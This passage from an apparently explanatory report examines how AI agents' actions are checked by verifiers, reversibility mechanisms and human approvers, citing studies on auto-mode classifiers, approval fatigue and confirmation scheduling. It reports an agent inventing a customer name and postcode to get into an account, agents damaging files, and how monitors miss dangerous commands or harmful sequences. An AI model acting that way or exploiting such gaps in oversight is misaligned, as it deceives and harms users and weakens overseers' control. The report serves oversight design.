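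The classes also depend on judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, his ratings matched the project's draft list for only 75, and he rated most of the others higher. The project's software treats an unknown tool as irreversible, which is a sensible default.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts them at 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made through its public interface. The figure is uncertain because Claude classified each call in isolation, and it may be quite different outside software engineering, which accounted for almost half of the calls. If the share is near 1%, checking every irreversible action adds little to the cost of a run.

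### When a check is worth its price

Let e be the probability that the action is wrong and H the harm averted by stopping a wrong one. As before, p_a is the share of wrong work the verifier accepts and p_r the share of correct work it rejects. If a check costs c and a false reject costs F, the harness should check first when

e × (1 − p_a) × H > c + (1 − e) × p_r × F.

Suppose 21% of finished sales reports are wrong, as in the earlier comparison of final checks, and sending a wrong one costs the distributor 500 euros in corrections and lost goodwill. The fairly good verifier accepts 20% of wrong reports and rejects 10% of correct ones. A check costs 2 euros, and a false reject costs 5 euros in extra work and delay. If the agent corrects every rejected report before sending it, the check prevents an average loss of 0.21 × 0.8 × 500 = 84 euros per report. Checking and false rejects together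 cost an average of 2 + 0.79 × 0.1 × 5, or about 2.40 euros per report. The check would still pay for itself if only one report in 160 were wrong.

Different errors in the same action can justify separate checks. Suppose the agent adds a wrong address to one in 1,000 of the emails it uses to send reports, and a competitor who receives a report can do 50,000 euros of damage with it. A program that compares the addresses with the client list costs almost nothing and prevents an average of nearly 50 euros of damage per report.

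The same reasoning can determine how strict a check should be. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks potentially damaging commands before they run. A fast filter blocks any doubtful command, and a slower stage then reasons about the blocked ones. Anthropic measured how often this check blocked safe commands and how often it allowed dangerous ones.

| Check | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
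|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Filter, then slower stage | 17% | 0.4% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a false reject costs 10 cents, the fast filter alone is better once a dangerous action would do more than about 78 euros of harm. Below that, the interruptions cost more than the harm the additional catches prevent. A false reject can cost this little because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task.

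The figures for dangerous actions come from only 52 real cases, so the true value of the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 planted commands in a later test. In most of the real-case misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A check on the sales email should therefore compare the action with the distributor's exact instruction to the agent, because permission to send the report to clients doesn't cover sending it to suppliers.

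### Making the action reversible

Developers can often redesign an irreversible action so that a mistake does no harm, or less harm, before a check finds it.

| Method | In the sales report | What the method can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes the email, but only the harness can send it | Harm from an error that the check misses |
| Staging copy | The agent corrects orders in a copy, and the harness updates the live database later | Conflicts with changes that other people make in the meantime |
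| Dry run | A program lists the recipients and attachments without sending anything | Differences between the trial and the real action |
| Delayed execution | The mail server holds the email for an hour | Harm if nobody checks it within the hour |
| Limit on amount | The agent can email five clients before the next check | Harm to those five clients |

A dry run can be very close to the real action. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that saves a coding agent's working environment, runs the proposed command there and reports the effects to an approver. If the approver allows the command, the system keeps the result, so the command runs only once. The system blocks outgoing network connections during the trial because it couldn't undo their effects, but it reports where the command tried to connect and which files it had read beforehand. The trial therefore works well for a command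 that deletes files, but for one that sends an email it can show only the attempt to send.

If a developer plans to rely on recovery, the approver should know what it would involve before approving the action. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before approval so that the approver can inspect them. *Parallax* (2026) saves the affected files or records before any destructive action, but recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system, where a saved copy doesn't help.

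*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines drafts with staging copies. The system sends the agent's changes to a separate copy of the files and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. The agent can read its own changes and continue working as if they were real. When the task is complete, the system checks all the changes and messages together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both.

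With this arrangement, a single check at the end can be enough again, even for a task with many irreversible actions. This works only if the harness controls every tool that can affect the outside world and releases exactly what the verifier checked. The agent must also be able to finish without a real response to anything in the outbox. The sales report meets the last condition because the email is its final step. If the agent had to email a client at step 7 to ask how to group products, it couldn't continue without a reply, so the email would need its own check.

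A developer can check these conditions before the run starts. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a task's *reversibility ratio*, which depends on the agent's tools and is therefore known in advance. But few existing systems can undo an agent's actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms for undoing outside effects such as payments were rarer still.

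### What happens after a verifier blocks an action

After a wrong action is stopped, the agent still has to complete the task. *The Verifier Tax* measured what agents do next, using 50 airline and 115 online-shop tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The agents had to follow written rules when changing bookings and orders, such as confirming the customer's identity first. The agents ran on gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

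In the checked design, the same model served as planner, agent and verifier. The verifier had the rules and examined every action before it took effect. When it blocked an action, it gave a reason, and the agent revised its proposal. The table compares this design with an agent working alone.

| Model and tasks | Completed, alone | Completed, checked | Completed without a violation, alone | Completed without a violation, checked |
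|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier blocked 94% of gpt-oss-20b's rule-breaking proposals in the shop, yet almost every task the agent completed still involved a violation. One violation is enough to spoil a run, and the most common was using an invented name or customer number. In one unchecked run, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode and gained access to an account. The verifier's instructions were to approve all customer searches, which probably let many such violations through. Some of the recorded violations may also be labelling errors, because a program labelled them and gpt-oss-20b itself provided the second opinion.

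Checking slowed some runs without clearly changing how many succeeded in the end. By turn 5, gpt-oss-20b had completed 16.0% of the airline tasks without checks and 9.3% with them, but the gap had closed by the end. GLM-4-9B did equally well with and without checks at turn 10. By turn 30 it was about three points behind with checks, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. Allowing more turns helped little in a separate test of gpt-oss-20b on the shop tasks. Its success rate rose by two points when the limit went from 15 turns to 30, and not at all beyond that.

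The 2.0- to 2.8-fold increase in token use was largest for gpt-oss-20b on airline tasks, where the average rose from 32,500 to 90,100 tokens. Some of the extra tokens went to checks on greetings and other harmless actions, which the harm-based rule would skip. Looking up a customer isn't harmless, though, because it can expose someone else's data. *The Verifier Tax* recommends that a program reject any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session, which would catch the invented names without another call to a model.

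After three rejections in the same turn, the harness accepted the agent's last proposal so that the experiment could continue. This happened in only 28 runs, but a live system should never accept an irreversible action this way. Claude Code's auto mode instead stops after three blocks in a row or 20 in total and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the run.

### Acceptable actions with an unacceptable result

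A verifier that judges actions one at a time can approve every action in a harmful sequence. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating a service failure reads the logs, summarizes them and posts the summary to the team's chat channel. Each action is normal for the task, but the logs contain a secret key, and the summary reveals it. For the sales report, the agent is allowed to read each client's orders and to email all the clients. But if it emails them a table of sales by client, every client learns what its competitors buy.

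A guard therefore needs to take earlier actions into account, as *PASTABench* (2026) and *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) both argue. For some limits, it only has to keep a running total. Twenty payments of 400 euros stay under a limit of 500 euros per payment, but they add up to 8,000 euros. For confidential data, Cordon records which results the agent used to produce each later one. It can then trace a message back to a secret even if the agent has reworded the secret.

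Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that ended in a harmful action. Existing kinds of defence, such as rules for single tools and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 in time, detected another five only after the harm, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the workflows around the risks that Cordon is designed to track, so the result doesn't show how it would handle other risks.

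A simpler rule is that once the agent has read data, it needs approval before sending anything outside, unless the destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi applied this rule to 2,158 recorded runs, some of which contained instructions planted by an attacker. They could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The rule would have required approval for all 29, while a rule that requires approval only for changes would have covered 18. The first rule covers the other 11 because it treats a web request as a possible leak, since the address of a page can carry data to an attacker.

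In 1,209 runs without an attack, the stricter rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. But both rules would have interrupted most of the runs that had originally succeeded. The test used an empty list of approved destinations, so adding the clients' addresses would probably avoid some of the interruptions.

Harm can also build up over several runs. Cordon treats each new task separately, so it could approve a small discount for the same client every week without accounting for the total. To enforce a limit on that total, the distributor has to track it outside any single run.

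## When a person does the checking

A program can check the order table a thousand times without becoming less reliable, but a person needs time to remember the task before each check and tends to look less carefully the more often they are asked. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention.

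### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task to get used to the agents, and only the final result of the other four.

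Most participants first compared the final screen with what they had expected (*confirmation*). If it looked wrong, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the mistake (*diagnosis*). They then told the agent how to fix it (*correction*) and waited while it repeated the work from that step on (*redo*). Participants reached diagnosis in 35 of the 40 trials and correction in 33.

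There were exceptions. Two experienced Overcooked players jumped straight to the important moments, and participants in two of the invoice trials fixed the spreadsheet themselves. In three Overcooked trials, participants saw that something was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Checking everything was no more popular, and one participant would rather have done the work without an agent.

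### Scheduling confirmations

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model of how long a task takes. Suppose a person has confirmed the work up to step i and will next confirm it after step j. Let C be the time for a confirmation, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and R the time the agent needs to redo one step. V(i) is the expected time still to come after step i under the best schedule. Choosing j then takes an expected time of

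C + P(no mistake) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake at step m) × [(m − i)D + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. V(i) is the smallest value that any choice of j gives. Dynamic programming finds the schedule by working backwards from the last step, much as in factory inspection, and both the error rates and the times can differ between steps. The time to explain a correction doesn't affect the schedule, because the person has to correct every mistake sooner or later.

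The agent keeps all the steps before the mistake, including those that a rollback to the last checkpoint would discard, but the person has to find the faulty step. The model assumes that the person always finds it, that results are clearly right or wrong, and that a mistake spoils everything after it until someone corrects it.

Suppose each step of the sales report has a 5% chance of going wrong, inspecting a step takes half a minute, and redoing one takes a minute. A confirmation might take one minute for someone following the run and three for someone returning to it from other work. The table gives the expected minutes, excluding the agent's first pass through the 16 steps and the time spent explaining corrections.

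| Confirm after every | Total, 1-minute confirmations | Total, 3-minute confirmations | Total without waiting, 3-minute confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 18.1 | 51.8 | 50.9 |
| 2 steps | 10.7 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| 4 steps | 7.9 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| 8 steps | 8.3 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| 16 steps | 11.8 | 15.5 | 8.3 |

These figures are for a plan whose remaining confirmation points stay fixed after a mistake, although the full method can move them. When a confirmation takes one minute, three confirmations are best and four are nearly as good. At three minutes, two are best. Above about four and a half minutes, a single confirmation before the email is best.

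The last column leaves out the time the person spends waiting while the agent redoes steps. Zhou and colleagues count a minute of waiting the same as a minute of reading. If the person can do something else while waiting and each confirmation takes three minutes, a single confirmation at the end takes the least of their time.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single confirmation at the end. The 48 participants each supervised a simulated agent in three domains, once with each schedule. They also supervised one run without a mistake, so that they wouldn't expect a mistake every time.

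| Domain | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Assumed time to redo a step | Time saved by intermediate confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 seconds | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 15.6% |

The accuracy figures came from trial runs with real agents. The confirmation and diagnosis times came from a pilot with ten people, and Zhou and colleagues adjusted them as the study went on. One simulation of the image-editing task used 10 seconds to confirm and 3 seconds to inspect a step.

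The researchers planted mistakes modeled on failures they had seen in real agents. The shopping agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item, the image editor selected the wrong area, and the Overcooked agent went to the tomatoes when it needed onions. Participants clicked on the first wrong step, and the simulated agent redid everything from that step on.

Intermediate confirmation cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred it, seven preferred to confirm at the end, and two had no preference. Each confirmation was also 38% shorter on average, because participants had fewer steps to consider.

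Intermediate confirmation cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The average saving therefore depends on where the researchers placed the mistakes. The comparison also used runs with one mistake each. At the assumed accuracies, about a third of runs would have no mistake, and extra confirmations would only slow those down. Other runs would have several mistakes.

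Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the measured time. Seven runs at the average length would take almost half an hour, but sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so participants apparently didn't sit through all the waiting included in the results. They also had no other work to interrupt. In an office, a confirmation would probably take longer and be less welcome.

The 81% preference was only over confirming at the end, because participants did not try confirming every step. Zhou and colleagues only simulated that, as one end of a range of schedules that placed confirmations at random. Schedules with very few or very many confirmations took longer, and the model's schedule took the least time in all three domains. But the simulation used the model's own assumptions, so it shows that the method finds a good schedule under those assumptions, not how people would behave if they had to confirm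 every step.

### When approval becomes a habit

People often miss mistakes when they answer permission prompts, although the model assumes they notice every one. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The share who rejected it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone who approved every step of the sales report would reach 50 prompts during the fourth report.

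Claude Code's users reject 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands at the same rate, their approval would lower the odds that a command is dangerous by only 11%. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. The decline may not all be due to fatigue, because the testers who saw more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

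The testers and auto mode also tended to miss the same dangerous commands. Auto mode let 116 through, and the testers stopped only six of those, so having a person review the commands auto mode allowed would have caught very few more.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it was comparing people with its own product. Willison (2026), a software developer, wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions, but accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) supports the point about fatigue, citing earlier studies in which few users read or understood the permissions they granted when installing an app.

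A person may approve a harmful command because the prompt doesn't show what it will do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't measure how risky automatic approval is.

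Users seem to check plans more closely than individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably because users changed their minds, not because they found errors. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and displays of changed text give users the most information, while the most common prompt is a single line with a raw command.

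But a plan that says "remove duplicate orders" looks equally good whether or not the agent will recognize one region's number format. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details. So the distributor also needs a confirmation after step 8. It should show the number of orders removed in each region and each region's total next to the figure in the accounts, because a reviewer will notice a zero beside one region much more easily than a missing line in a script.

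### Watching and interrupting

A person can approve the agent's work at fixed points, where the agent stops until they answer, or let it run, watch, and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people move towards watching as they gain experience with Claude Code. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.

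Anthropic plausibly takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but the figures compare newcomers with people who kept using the product, and they don't measure how many mistakes users missed. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and in another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Independent data suggest that most corrections come after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the result after about 46%, based on a model's classification of their messages. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, far less often than Anthropic had reported.

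The median turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds, so someone who reviews the work only at the end of each turn still checks it often. Reviewing this way offers much less protection when the agent works for nearly an hour before it stops, as it did in the longest turns.

People also find it hard to watch for that long. Six of the eight participants in Zhou and colleagues' study said that being able to take control left them unsure when to look. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of software practitioners said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% said they reviewed changes step by step.

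Watching can be enough for steps the harness can undo, but not for step 16, because the agent can send the email while the person is looking at another window.

### When one confirmation at the end is better

A person who checks only at the end can work undisturbed while the agent runs, and then has a complete report to judge. Someone who checks halfway through may not know whether a strange-looking table is a mistake or just unfinished.

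This is a good argument when the person has other work to do and the task meets the earlier conditions for a single final check. It is stronger if mistakes tend to come late, because intermediate confirmations slowed Zhou and colleagues' participants in that case.

Often, though, mistakes aren't visible in the finished work. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and made an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three worked out the correct answer.

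A second study asked twelve people to judge finished runs. With a flowchart of the agent's process, they judged 39% of the wrong answers correctly, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they judged 65% correctly. The tasks differed between the two displays, and the groups were small, but the result suggests that the list is more helpful than the flowchart to someone who checks only once. For the sales report, the note "assumed that products with the same name are the same product" would be more useful than a description of all 16 steps.

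One participant in the first study found it hard to go back into a long run after missing the right moment to check. Several wanted to return to the faulty step, change it and continue from there, which is possible if the run's earlier states were saved.

The distributor can have a person check the merged table without interrupting them at step 8 or leaving everything to the end. The harness can save the table in a queue and let the agent carry on with steps 9 to 15. The person looks at the table when they next have a break, and if they find the duplicates, the agent redoes the later steps. If 10 branches produce reports on the same day, the person can check all the tables in one sitting. If two of the three minutes per confirmation are spent remembering the task, ten separate confirmations take 30 minutes, while checking all ten in one sitting takes about 12.

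A person with a long queue may click through it without checking the work, as can happen with other prompts. The distributor can test for this by occasionally adding a copy of a table with planted duplicates and recording whether the person rejects it. If they usually don't, the queue is too long or the duplicates are too hard to see in the display.
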